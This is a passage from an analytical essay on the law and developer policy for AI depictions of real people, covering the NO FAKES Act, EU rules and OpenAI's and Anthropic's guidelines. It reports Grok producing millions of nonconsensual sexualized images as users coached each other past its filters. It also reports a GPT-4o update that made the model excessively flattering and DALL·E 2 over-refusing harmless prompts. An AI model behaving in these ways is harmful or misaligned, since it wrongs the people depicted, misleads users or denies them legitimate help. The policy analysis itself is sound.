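A platform also risks more by keeping a clip than by removing it. If it reasonably but wrongly believes that a clip is not a digital replica, it owes only actual damages. The bill has no similar reduction for a platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a realistic clip is satire, so a cautious lawyer would advise removing the clip.

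The person who sent the notice can also ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify the user, and the clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order. This helps victims of scams and harassment, but it could expose an anonymous satirist before a judge has considered whether the satire was lawful.

### The dispute in Congress

The sponsors base their case on harms that existing law handles unevenly. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2026) gives two examples in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. "Heart on My Sleeve", a song in cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd, drew hundreds of thousands of listens before streaming services removed it. In Maryland, police arrested a high school athletic director over a fake recording in which the school's principal seemed to make racist remarks about students and staff.

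Senator Chris Coons, the bill's lead sponsor, argues that every American should decide how others use their voice and likeness. The bill has support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the large record companies, YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI. OpenAI's support is some evidence that a model developer can accept the rules, though the safe harbor for general-purpose tools makes that easier for OpenAI.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026, but several senators had reservations. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that Mike Lee of Utah warned Congress not to "inadvertently chill free speech" while protecting creators. Ted Cruz of Texas, Eric Schmitt of Missouri and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, also raised concerns, though Padilla thought the revised version was much better.

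On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he asked whether the bill might apply to satire from The Onion or the AI-generated pictures that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that it was aimed at online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". It had not become law by early December 2026.

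Cruz's example is weaker than his general concern. The Onion would probably win a lawsuit under the satire exclusion, and most of its work is text, which the bill does not cover. The more likely danger is that a platform removes a satirical video after receiving a notice and never restores it. The technology industry group NetChoice similarly argues that the penalties would push platforms to remove lawful material. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Katharine Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of "internet censorship" instead of addressing the real privacy harms of replicas.

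Blackburn's reply about scams doesn't fully answer them, because the bill applies to much more than scams. The recording of the principal deceived people, and a narrow law against harmful impersonation would cover it. A song labeled as a clone deceives nobody, and the argument for restricting it is about artists' income and control. Both may deserve a remedy, but quick removal is much easier to justify for the recording, because a false accusation can ruin someone's career in a day, while a singer can usually recover lost royalties later.

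### Tennessee, Denmark and the European Union

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extended the state's protection of names and likenesses to voices, including simulated ones. Like the federal bill, it lets record companies act for their artists and covers tools whose main purpose is to make unauthorized likenesses. Donaldson notes that the federal bill would leave the act in place, because the bill preserves claims under state laws that existed on January 2, 2025. Developers would therefore still face different rules in different states, which NetChoice also complains about.

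Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025 through an amendment to copyright law. People could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice, and the right would last for 50 years after death. The proposal allows satire and parody. It would protect ordinary people as well as performers, so the office worker could object to a realistic video of himself even if his face has no market value.

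The EU's AI Act instead deals with deception. Its labeling rule, which the Act scheduled to apply from August 2, 2026, covers "deep fakes", meaning AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. Anyone who uses an AI system to make one must disclose that the content is artificial, unless they make it for purely personal reasons. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment. A separate rule requires companies that provide generative AI systems to make their output detectable as artificial.

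The EU rule and the American bill lead to opposite results for some requests. An honestly labeled love song in a cloned voice would comply with the EU's labeling rule but could violate the NO FAKES Act. If the senator agreed to appear in a fake resignation video, she would have no claim under the NO FAKES Act, but an unlabeled version made by her staff would break the EU rule. A model needs to consider both consent and deception, because the video could still deceive voters even if she consented to it.

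### Who can consent, and to what

Users who ask a model to clone a voice often say that the speaker has agreed. The simplest case is a user cloning their own voice, which a developer can check by asking them to read a random sentence aloud. When the voice belongs to somebody else, the model has only the user's word. That may be enough for a private birthday message, but not for an advertisement or a fabricated recording of a school principal.

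The person depicted may also have signed away the right to permit a replica, as ballplayers could under *Haelan*. The NO FAKES Act would bar living people from selling that right outright, and creditors could not take it in bankruptcy. But the bill would allow exclusive licenses of up to ten years, so a singer who invites a user to make a cloned duet might still have no right to permit it.

A license for a child's digital replica could last at most five years and would end when the child turned 18. A court would have to approve it, and a parent's signature alone would not be enough. These licensing rules would not apply where a union contract already covers digital replicas.

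Consent also has to be specific. Lehrman and Sage agreed to make recordings, but they allege that Lovo used the recordings for something they never agreed to. The bill would require a signed, written license with a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. "Narration for the company's safety videos" would probably qualify, but "any use in any medium" probably wouldn't. A model can apply the same standard without any paperwork. If a user says that a colleague agreed to appear in a training video, that agreement doesn't cover a clip in which he praises a political candidate.

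People can also change their minds after consenting. The bill has no general right to withdraw consent, and a replica made under a license could stay in use after the license expired, as long as the use followed its terms. A film company would therefore not have to destroy a finished film. European data protection law lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, although withdrawal does not make earlier uses unlawful. A developer can easily take a sensible middle position by having its model stop making new replicas of anyone who withdraws consent, while leaving existing works alone. For example, if a narrator quit a company and withdrew her consent, the company could keep using its old recordings, but the model would not make new ones in her voice.

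### Who speaks for the dead

Under the NO FAKES Act, heirs would control digital replicas for ten years after a person's death. They could renew the right five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing that they had recently authorized public uses of the voice or likeness. Having recordings or films on sale would count as use, so renewal would be easy for a famous singer's heirs and difficult for most other families.

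The bill would also cover people who are already dead. If someone died at least ten years before it passed, their heirs would have to register within 90 days of the law taking effect and show recent use. Elvis Presley died in 1977, so his estate could probably keep the right until 2047. Under Tennessee's law, the right can last as long as the heirs keep using it commercially.

The basketball player LeBron James and Presley's estate each went to court in November 2026 over alleged misuse of their likenesses. James can claim a commercial interest, and as a living person he can also object to losing control or dignity. An estate's claim is mainly commercial. Presley cannot feel humiliated or change his mind about what he would endorse, and his heirs, who earn money from the decision, can only guess at his wishes.

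Heirs' permission is therefore better evidence that nobody will lose income than it is of what the dead person wanted. If a singer refused all advertising during her life and her heirs license a clone of her for a soft drink commercial, the commercial may be lawful and still go against her stated wishes. Her own written instructions would be better evidence than her heirs' signature. But heirs should not be able to block portrayals of historical figures. The civil rights leader's family may dislike a play that shows him as vain or frightened, and the playwright should still be able to write it.

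Most requests about the dead will come from people who knew them. Suppose a user has recordings of her grandmother and wants to hear that voice read a bedtime story to her children. The bill would not cover this private use, which would probably harm no one. If the user's brother finds the clone upsetting, no rule settles which of them speaks for their grandmother, and a model is in no position to choose. It can make the story for the user's household and decline to fake a message left by their grandmother for him.

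A replica can deceive people even after all legal rights to the person's likeness have expired. Under the bill, nobody would own the right to make replicas of a president who has been dead for more than 70 years. But a fake recording of him admitting to ordering a massacre could still end up in a school lesson as evidence, so the model should make it recognizable as fiction whether or not anyone is left to ask for permission.

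## Sexual images of real people

A fake nude picture of a living person can do serious harm even when everyone who sees it knows a computer made it. This differs from a fake recording of a dead president, which loses most of its power to harm once listeners know it is fiction.

Courts' tests for protecting expression mostly don't account for this harm. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a realistic picture of her naked on a throne in a flooded cathedral, to share with friends for free. The throne and cathedral are creative additions, so the picture might pass the whole-work version of the transformative use test. Even the identity version might protect it, since the Ninth Circuit suggested in Dustin Hoffman's case that putting his head on another body was transformative. The picture passes the relatedness test because it is about the colleague and advertises nothing,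 and it passes the Rogers test because it doesn't claim that she posed for it. Her identity has no commercial value for the user to exploit. A court balancing the interests could consider her humiliation, but the judges in the fantasy baseball case gave mental anguish no weight.

Strict scrutiny may not prevent states from restricting such pictures. The highest courts of Vermont and Minnesota applied it to laws against sharing real intimate pictures without consent and upheld both, largely because of the state's interest in privacy. That reasoning fits a fake less well, because a fake reveals nothing true about the person's body and the interest at stake is dignity. Under the scheme that Post and Rothman propose, labeling the picture as fake might defeat the colleague's claim, because dignity claims in public discourse generally require deliberate deception.

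### Why a label does not repair the harm

A label may stop the colleague's friends from falsely believing that she posed for the picture, but they will still have seen it, and she will still have to work with them.

Some of the worst sexual images of real people deceived nobody. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes how Grok edited a bikini onto an image of the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis. Grok also accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. A rule for models should cover the dead as well, because such images can humiliate their families.

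The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI tools for making such images. It describes the images as sexual violence and abuse, and lists dignity first among the interests they threaten. When the ban began to apply, EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that removing the material afterwards or "being transparent about it" was far from enough, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

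### Grok's image edits in early 2026

The chatbot in Indicator's examples was Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and has its own account on his social network X. On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could reply to a woman's picture of herself and ask Grok to remove her clothes or put her in a bikini or a sexual pose. Grok then posted the result publicly. Users also coached one another on how to word the requests.

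The New York Times reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and that at least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. For this estimate, the newspaper ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to classify pictures as sexual or not. Staff then checked a selection by hand.

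The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classified 12,995 of them as sexualized, which implies about 3 million in all. This estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that sample is so small, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from chance alone, and judging age by appearance adds more error.

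Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess how many of the images lacked consent. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves or of invented people. But a researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, The Guardian reported. That sample is too small to generalize from. Still, if only one in ten of the 3 million images lacked consent, Grok made 300,000 nonconsensual images in 11 days.

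X limited the feature to paying users on January 9, which gave it a record of who was paying but did not stop the abuse. On January 14 it added technical barriers to undressing real people, banned edits that put them in revealing clothes, and blocked the feature where it was illegal. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* said the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people after these changes.

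xAI's acceptable use policy had already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, so the company had a suitable rule and failed to enforce it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. The European Commission opened another under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and had not reached a decision by early December 2026. The law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

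### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU ban

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It also covers "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, that the person depicted had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor.

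Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The act gives the person who posted the material no formal way to contest a removal, so someone could misuse the request process to get lawful satire taken down.

The definition of a forgery requires a court to view the picture as a whole, so a publisher could argue that a prominent "AI-generated" label makes the picture distinguishable from a real one. If a court accepted this argument, the label would protect the publisher but do little for the victim.

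The EU ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, and deals mainly with the tools. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new wording. It prohibits AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent to that use. A company breaks the rule in either of two situations:

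- It supplies a system intended for this purpose.
- It supplies a general system that foreseeably and repeatably makes such material, and it lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse.

A company that offers a general image editor therefore cannot avoid liability just by saying that it never intended the editor to undress people. Its safeguards must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

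| Who | TAKE IT DOWN Act | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Person who makes the image | Only if they publish it or threaten to | Yes, if they use the system for this purpose, but private users may fall outside |
| Person who shares it | Yes, as a crime | No, though national criminal law may apply |
| Platform that hosts it | Must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | No, though the Digital Services Act applies |
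| Company that supplies the tool | Not for supplying it | Yes |

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers private users, because its definition of a "deployer", someone who uses an AI system, excludes personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph may therefore face national criminal law instead. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline for platforms to remove these images.

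Both laws would also fail to cover many of Grok's edits. The European Union's law excludes partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or explicit activity, and the American definition does not cover an ordinary bikini. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53 percent of a separate set of more than 20,000 Grok images. A developer that followed only the two laws could let its model put strangers in bikinis on request.

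*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" websites were still available in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. Most relied on checkboxes and pop-up warnings to establish consent. The investigators uploaded a realistic picture of an invented person to ten sites. No site rejected the picture for its content, and six returned a nude image for free. The test cannot prove that the sites would accept a real victim's photograph, since the person was invented, but a checkbox would stop few people from uploading one.

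The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7 percent of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, as Jarovsky notes, it is the lower of the two, so a small site with €2 million in turnover would risk at most €140,000. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labeled Qwen, which is the name of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download and run. Rules built into a commercial model can't stop someone from running a different model that lacks those rules.

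### The case for a flat rule

A general-purpose model should never make a realistic image, video or recording that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows the person in sexual activity. It should follow this as a flat rule instead of weighing each request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already includes a suitable type of rule, called a "root" rule, which neither users nor the businesses building on OpenAI's models can override.

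The rule should be predictable, because two reviewers can usually agree on whether a picture shows a recognizable person naked, even if they disagree about its artistic value. It is also hard to manipulate, because the EU definition depends on whether the face, voice or body looks or sounds credible, however unrealistic the setting. Setting the picture in a flooded cathedral therefore makes no difference, and neither does claiming that it is for an art class.

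A flat rule is most useful where mistakes are hard to undo. When a model wrongly makes a sexual image of someone, that person may spend years finding and reporting copies. A user who is wrongly refused loses one picture and can usually draw a cartoon or write a scene instead.

The bikini edits call for an additional rule that a model should not edit a real person's photograph to undress or sexualize them. The model can apply this rule by comparing the result with the original photograph. A ban on nudity alone would still allow much of what Grok did, and a ban on all swimwear would block pictures of an Olympic swimmer in a race. Some cases would still require judgment, such as when a shopper wants to see how a swimsuit would look on her. A clothing company could build a separate service for this, with its own checks on who is in the picture.

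Developers also shouldn't apply the rule to everything that mentions sex. A model can still draw an anatomical diagram of an unidentifiable body, summarize a court case about a sex scandal or help a victim ask for an image to be removed, which would be an especially bad request to refuse.

### Satire, romance and consent

The strongest objection to a flat rule against photorealistic sexual images of real people is that it would block sexual satire of politicians. Illma Gore's nude portrait of Donald Trump made a political point, and the *Hustler* parody of Jerry Falwell was sexual throughout. But Gore's portrait was an artwork, not a fake photograph, and the obscene part of the parody was its text. The rule would still allow a model to draw a president as a naked emperor in an obvious cartoon. It would block only a photorealistic version, and the photorealism adds little to the joke.

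An exception for realistic satire would also expose the people abusers already target. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to sexual deepfakes. Forty-six were women, about one in six of the women in the parliament. These counts include matches from old search results for pages that may never have held an image. The audit found live manipulated images of eight members, all of them women. If satire were an excuse, anyone who wanted such an image could say it was a comment on the member's politics.

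An explicit cartoon of the office worker could humiliate him much as a photograph would, and it makes no public point that might justify the harm. A model should decline to draw it too, but should be more willing to draw crude cartoons of people in power.

If a user asks for a story in which two adult members of a famous band fall in love on tour and kiss at the end, a model can write it, as long as it doesn't present the romance as fact. Fans have long written such stories, and readers know they are invented. The case for refusing is stronger if the story becomes explicit, and stronger still if the character is a user's classmate, who may have to face everyone who reads it.

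Developers generally prohibit realistic sexual images of identifiable people, while their limits on text depend more on how explicit it is and whom it involves. The EU ban likewise covers images, video and audio but does not mention text. The rules differ because a reader has to imagine a written scene, while a realistic picture shows it with the person's own face. An explicit story that is acceptable as text can become unacceptable if a user has it performed in the cloned voice of one of the singers, because listeners hear something close to the singer taking part.

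The clearest drawback of a flat rule against these images is that it also blocks consenting adults. A user may want a nude portrait of herself, or an adult performer may want to license a replica. Neither request wrongs anyone if the consent is real, but a general-purpose model receives only a photograph and a claim about who is in it, and an abusive former partner could supply both. The EU requires services intended for such images to collect and demonstrate consent reliably, which a specialized company could do by checking identity and recording what the person agreed to. Until a developer builds a comparable system, its general model should decline these requests, though it can still offer a clothed portrait.

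### Minors

A model should never produce sexual content about a real person under 18, regardless of consent, purpose or style. The rule applies to text and cartoons as well as realistic images, and it covers sexual depictions of an adult actor as she looked in a film she made at 13. If the person could be a minor, the model should refuse.

The EU's separate ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material has no exception for consent. It does allow legally authorized work, such as police investigations and tests of a system's safeguards. A user who claims in a chat to be a police officer or safety tester has not shown that authority, so the model should refuse them as it would anyone else.

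## What developers' rules say and what models do

In July 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 blocked attempts to depict any public figure and rejected uploads of realistic faces. The company said it wanted to prevent deceptive pictures. The rule barred both a cartoon of the president as a toddler and a photorealistic picture of him under arrest.

The rest of the content policy was equally broad. It forbade eleven categories, including all political content, and gave no reasons. Grimm (2026), in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, suspects that OpenAI mainly wanted to protect its reputation. Grimm describes trying DALL·E 2 that month with the prompt "The crucified pope, painting by Francis Bacon", which combines two of the artist's favorite themes and names no particular pope. The system warned that further violations might get the account suspended, but did not say which rule the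 prompt had broken. This is one annoyed user's report, but it is a clear example of over-refusal, since hardly anyone would mistake such a painting for a record of a real event.

### From a ban to an opt-out list

OpenAI dropped the ban in March 2025, when it gave ChatGPT a new image generator. ChatGPT would now depict adult public figures, and those who objected could ask the company to stop. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, explained why in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025).

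Jang argued that people who write safety rules compare an everyday benefit, such as a funny meme, with the worst possible use of the same tool. The harm always outweighs one meme in that comparison, although millions of small jokes add up to something valuable. Refusals also prevent uses that nobody at the company has imagined, and no one notices the loss. Jang added that refusals can insult people. Earlier models had declined to make someone's eyes "look more Asian", which implied that looking Asian was somehow offensive.

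Jang wanted the rule on public figures to apply equally to everyone, so that employees wouldn't have to decide who was "important enough" for special treatment. OpenAI therefore let the people its models could depict decide for themselves whether to allow it.

Jang was right to distrust a ranking by importance. Staff would have had to judge how important an obscure county sheriff was, or a teenager famous for one embarrassing video, and might well have got both wrong. But the opt-out list doesn't remove the problem. A model can draw a person from a name alone only if its training data included enough pictures of them, so that data determines who needs to opt out. The list also helps only people who know about it, usually after they have seen a picture they hate.

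A reader asked in a comment on Jang's post about opt-outs for "normal" people. OpenAI had a different rule for many of those cases. Its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) barred users from editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. It also barred them from making images to impersonate, harass, intimidate or otherwise harm someone.

OpenAI let public figures opt out of being drawn from text prompts, but required consent from anyone whose photograph a user uploaded. This distinction is practical because a model can usually draw a private person's face only from an upload, so the consent rule covers them without anyone having to decide whether they are famous. However, the rule is too strict for politicians. A user could request a new cartoon of a senator without her permission, but could not add a clown nose to her official portrait.

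### Sora, King and Cranston

OpenAI launched its video model Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, along with a social app. Users could record their face and voice in a feature called cameo and choose who could put them in videos. OpenAI's policy was to block videos of living public figures unless they had opted in through cameo, but it allowed videos of dead historical figures without any opt-in.

Users made many AI videos of dead public figures. Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her videos of her late father, the comedian Robin Williams, and Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice asked the same about hers. On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would stop depicting King while the company improved its safeguards for historical figures. In a joint statement, they said that some users had made "disrespectful depictions" of him. They acknowledged a strong free speech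 interest in portraying historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. Representatives of other dead people could now opt out too.

OpenAI had good reason to act, since King's daughter should not have to keep opening videos that mock her father. But the pause also stopped a pupil from making a respectful history project about him. "Disrespectful" is as weak a standard as "outrageous", which Chief Justice Rehnquist rejected in Jerry Falwell's case. A company does not have to follow the De Havilland ruling that nobody owns history, but letting a family veto the use of King's image is a large concession because he is central to the history of the American civil rights movement.

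The actor Bryan Cranston complained that users had made videos with his face and voice during Sora's first weeks, though he had not opted in. On October 20, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agency groups. OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards, promised to deal quickly with complaints and repeated its support for the NO FAKES Act. Its policy had required consent from the start, so the main rule did not change. OpenAI's filters had failed to enforce that policy, as xAI's filters later failed with Grok.

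By March 2026, cameo had become "characters". OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes several kinds of control that a signed permission form would not give:

- People decided who could use their character and could withdraw access at any time.
- They could see every video that included their character, even another user's unpublished draft, and could delete or report it.
- They could turn on stricter limits, for instance against embarrassing situations or major changes to their appearance.

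Users could also make videos from photographs of family and friends after stating that everyone shown had agreed. That statement is much weaker evidence of consent than a recording made by the person, and OpenAI applied stricter limits to these videos than to characters. This makes sense because a user's word should carry some weight for a harmless clip of a cousin dancing, but it shouldn't justify everything the cousin might have agreed to.

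OpenAI closed Sora on April 26, 2026, a month after publishing these rules. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, so the closure is not evidence that consent rules made the product unpopular or unworkable.

| Date | Product | Default for public figures | What could change the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Blocked | Nothing |
| March 2025 | ChatGPT images | Allowed, if adult | The person's objection |
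| September 2025 | Sora 2 | Living people blocked, dead people allowed | A living person's consent |
| October 2025 | Sora 2 | The same, with King blocked | A living person's consent, or a request from a dead person's representatives |
| March 2026 | Sora | Blocked | A character set up by the person |

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI used opt-out for images and opt-in for video at the same time. It said Sora's rules were stricter than its image rules because video was more realistic and added motion and sound. This justifies caution about believable clips, but it is a weak reason to block an obvious cartoon.

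Opt-out and opt-in also fail in different ways. Under opt-out, the harm happens before anyone objects, as King's family found. The person depicted has to request the block, and may have to find a different form for every company. Under opt-in, people in power can prevent criticism by doing nothing. The senator would never set up a character that let strangers show her resigning to keep a lighthouse, and under Sora's March 2026 rules that alone would have blocked the clip. Opt-in suits Cranston, whose income depends on his performances, and the office worker, who has no public role. Neither default suits officeholders, because a politician can escape ridicule just as completely by filling in an opt-out form.

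### OpenAI's written rules for its models

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 have a narrower rule than either default. They prohibit using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, only if the person has not consented and the use could confuse people about what is authentic. The rule allows the cartoon senator and forbids the clip of the senator resigning at an ordinary podium. It resembles the Rogers test but does not require the deception to be explicit, which is an improvement for realistic media. Like the NO FAKES Act, it would allow a deceptive clip if the senator had consented to it, which is a weakness. It also does not cover the caricature of the office worker as a pig, because that confuses nobody, although OpenAI's separate rules on harassment might.

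The Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, covers more kinds of request. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells its models to refuse requests for private information about people. The answer depends on the person's role as well as the information, so a model should give a user the mayor's office number but not her personal one. The same reasoning would let a model write a sketch about the mayor's budget while leaving out her medical history.

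Another rule is that models should not engage in gratuitous abuse of individuals, but users can override it with an explicit instruction if no other rule prevents this. The Spec's example is a short, balding computer science professor who asks for a roast and gets jokes about his height and hairline. By asking to be roasted, he consents to the jokes. A user could give the same explicit instruction about a colleague, but a developer should treat that request differently because the colleague has not consented.

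The Spec also tells models not to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In its example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb one meter in radius and gives no sign of wanting to build one. The model should calculate the volume without asking whether the user plans to build the bomb. Where intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should assume good intent and help.

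This instruction is sound for depictions too, since a forger would lie if asked. But some questions can help the model decide where to put a label, such as whether the clip will appear alone or under a headline. The model would still decline to make an unmarked version, whatever the user says.

OpenAI accepts that some users can get around a refusal by reframing their request. It wants its models to refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but to tell a shopkeeper which methods to watch for, even though a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. The company calls this human misuse, which it can handle by taking action against accounts. This is a reasonable compromise for common knowledge about shoplifting, because the shopkeeper needs much of the same information as the thief. It works less well for a fake clip of a school principal making racist remarks. A user who says the clip is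 for a training course can usually use a labeled version instead, and suspending an account afterward will not restore the principal's reputation.

In a closer comparison from the Spec, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The goal may be legitimate, but the signature would be a forgery. The model should decline to copy it and offer to help with an appeal. If a seller asks for a famous surgeon's endorsement of vitamin gummies, the model should respond in much the same way, declining and offering to write an advertisement in the seller's own words.

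OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version organizes the guidance around five values because more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care. Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. That would be a serious fault in guidance on depicting people, where examples are more useful for difficult cases, such as the deadpan arrest picture for a satirical website, than for obvious ones, such as refusing to make a fake kidnapping call.

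### Anthropic's distinction between sincere and performative assertions

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. Its honesty requirements apply to sincere assertions, which are statements Claude presents as true in its own voice, but not to performative ones, which both Claude and the user understand are not Claude's own views. Claude is therefore not lying if it writes a speech, at a user's request, in which a dead president defends a tariff.

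Courts use a similar idea when they ask whether a reasonable reader would take a statement as fact, as they did with the *Hustler* page about Falwell. But courts consider what the work's readers would understand, while the distinction between sincere and performative assertions depends on what Claude and the user understand. When a user asks for a fake press release announcing the senator's resignation, both know it is invented, so writing it is performative, even though reporters who receive it will not know.

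The honesty rule therefore can't determine whether Claude should write the press release, and Anthropic does not intend it to. Requests to help deceive other people fall under the constitution's guidance on avoiding harm, under which Claude should weigh factors such as how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. This is close to ad hoc balancing, and the results are similarly hard to predict.

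The constitution offers a useful method for handling claims that Claude cannot check, which is to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Most people who ask for a birthday poem about a footballer are harmless, and the rare malicious one can do little with it. People who ask for a realistic recording of a named principal making racist remarks may mostly have innocent reasons too, but one liar could use it to end the principal's career. Since everyone who sends the same words gets the same answer, a sympathetic story helps a user only if it changes what most senders of that message would want.

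The distinction is easier to apply in role-play because the audience is usually the user. Claude can speak as a physicist without deceiving a pupil who set up the role-play, but it must not deny being an AI if the pupil sincerely asks.

### Other developers' rules

Most companies' rules on likeness are a line or two long. Google's prohibited use policy of December 2024 bans impersonating someone, living or dead, in order to deceive and without explicit disclosure. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. xAI's 2025 acceptable use policy prohibits violating a person's privacy or right of publicity. Meta's 2025 policy for its Llama models, which anyone can download, prohibits impersonating another person without consent, authorization or a legal right. The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs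 forbids cloning someone's voice without consent or a legal right, and blocks the voices of some prominent politicians.

| Rule | Closest legal test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no likeness without consent if it could confuse authenticity | Rogers | Implied confusion counts |
| OpenAI: no editing a real person's picture without consent | None of the tests | Protects control, which courts seldom do in public discourse |
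| Anthropic: honesty rules cover only sincere assertions | The reasonable-reader question in defamation law | Considers the user, not later viewers |
| Anthropic: weigh the harms and benefits | Ad hoc balancing | Covers harms that are not financial |
| Google: no undisclosed impersonation in order to deceive | Knowing falsehood, with balancing for exceptions | Covers the dead |
| xAI: no violation of the right of publicity | Whichever test the relevant state uses | Gives the user no answer of its own |
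| Meta: no impersonation without consent or a legal right | Partly Rogers | Consent can excuse deception |
| ElevenLabs: no cloning without consent or a legal right | *Midler* | Does not require a famous voice or an advertisement |

None of these companies has adopted the transformative use test as its main rule, which is probably wise, since their central concerns are consent and deception and the test measures neither. xAI's rule supplies no test, so a user who wants to sell a plain portrait of an actor would have to work out which state's law applies and then predict a judge's decision. Google's rule depends on whether the user intends to deceive, which a model can seldom observe. It works better as a reason to suspend an account, when the company can see what the user did with the picture.

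### What image models refuse

A written rule is weak evidence of what a model does. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests how well models follow their developers' published guidelines, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, even though the company's Model Spec had already prohibited such flattery. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its models do not yet fully follow it.

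The most detailed measurements are of image models. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models in March 2026 to measure how often they reproduce things such as characters, logos and famous faces. Eleven were commercial services from companies such as Google, OpenAI and Amazon, and three were open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers. Most of the researchers work for Sony AI, part of a group that owns film and music businesses.

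The study used 1,809 prompts about 201 subjects, nine for each. The 414 celebrity prompts therefore covered 46 people. Three of the nine named the subject, as in "A depiction of" followed by the name and occupation. The other six described the subject's appearance without the name. A separate AI model then judged whether each picture showed anyone or anything recognizable.

The researchers illustrated the results with the actor Daniel Craig. They sent four kinds of prompt to all fourteen models, for 56 attempts. The models refused seven times and produced a recognizable picture of him 19 times. The other 30 attempts produced pictures in which the judging model did not recognize him.

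These figures need some care:

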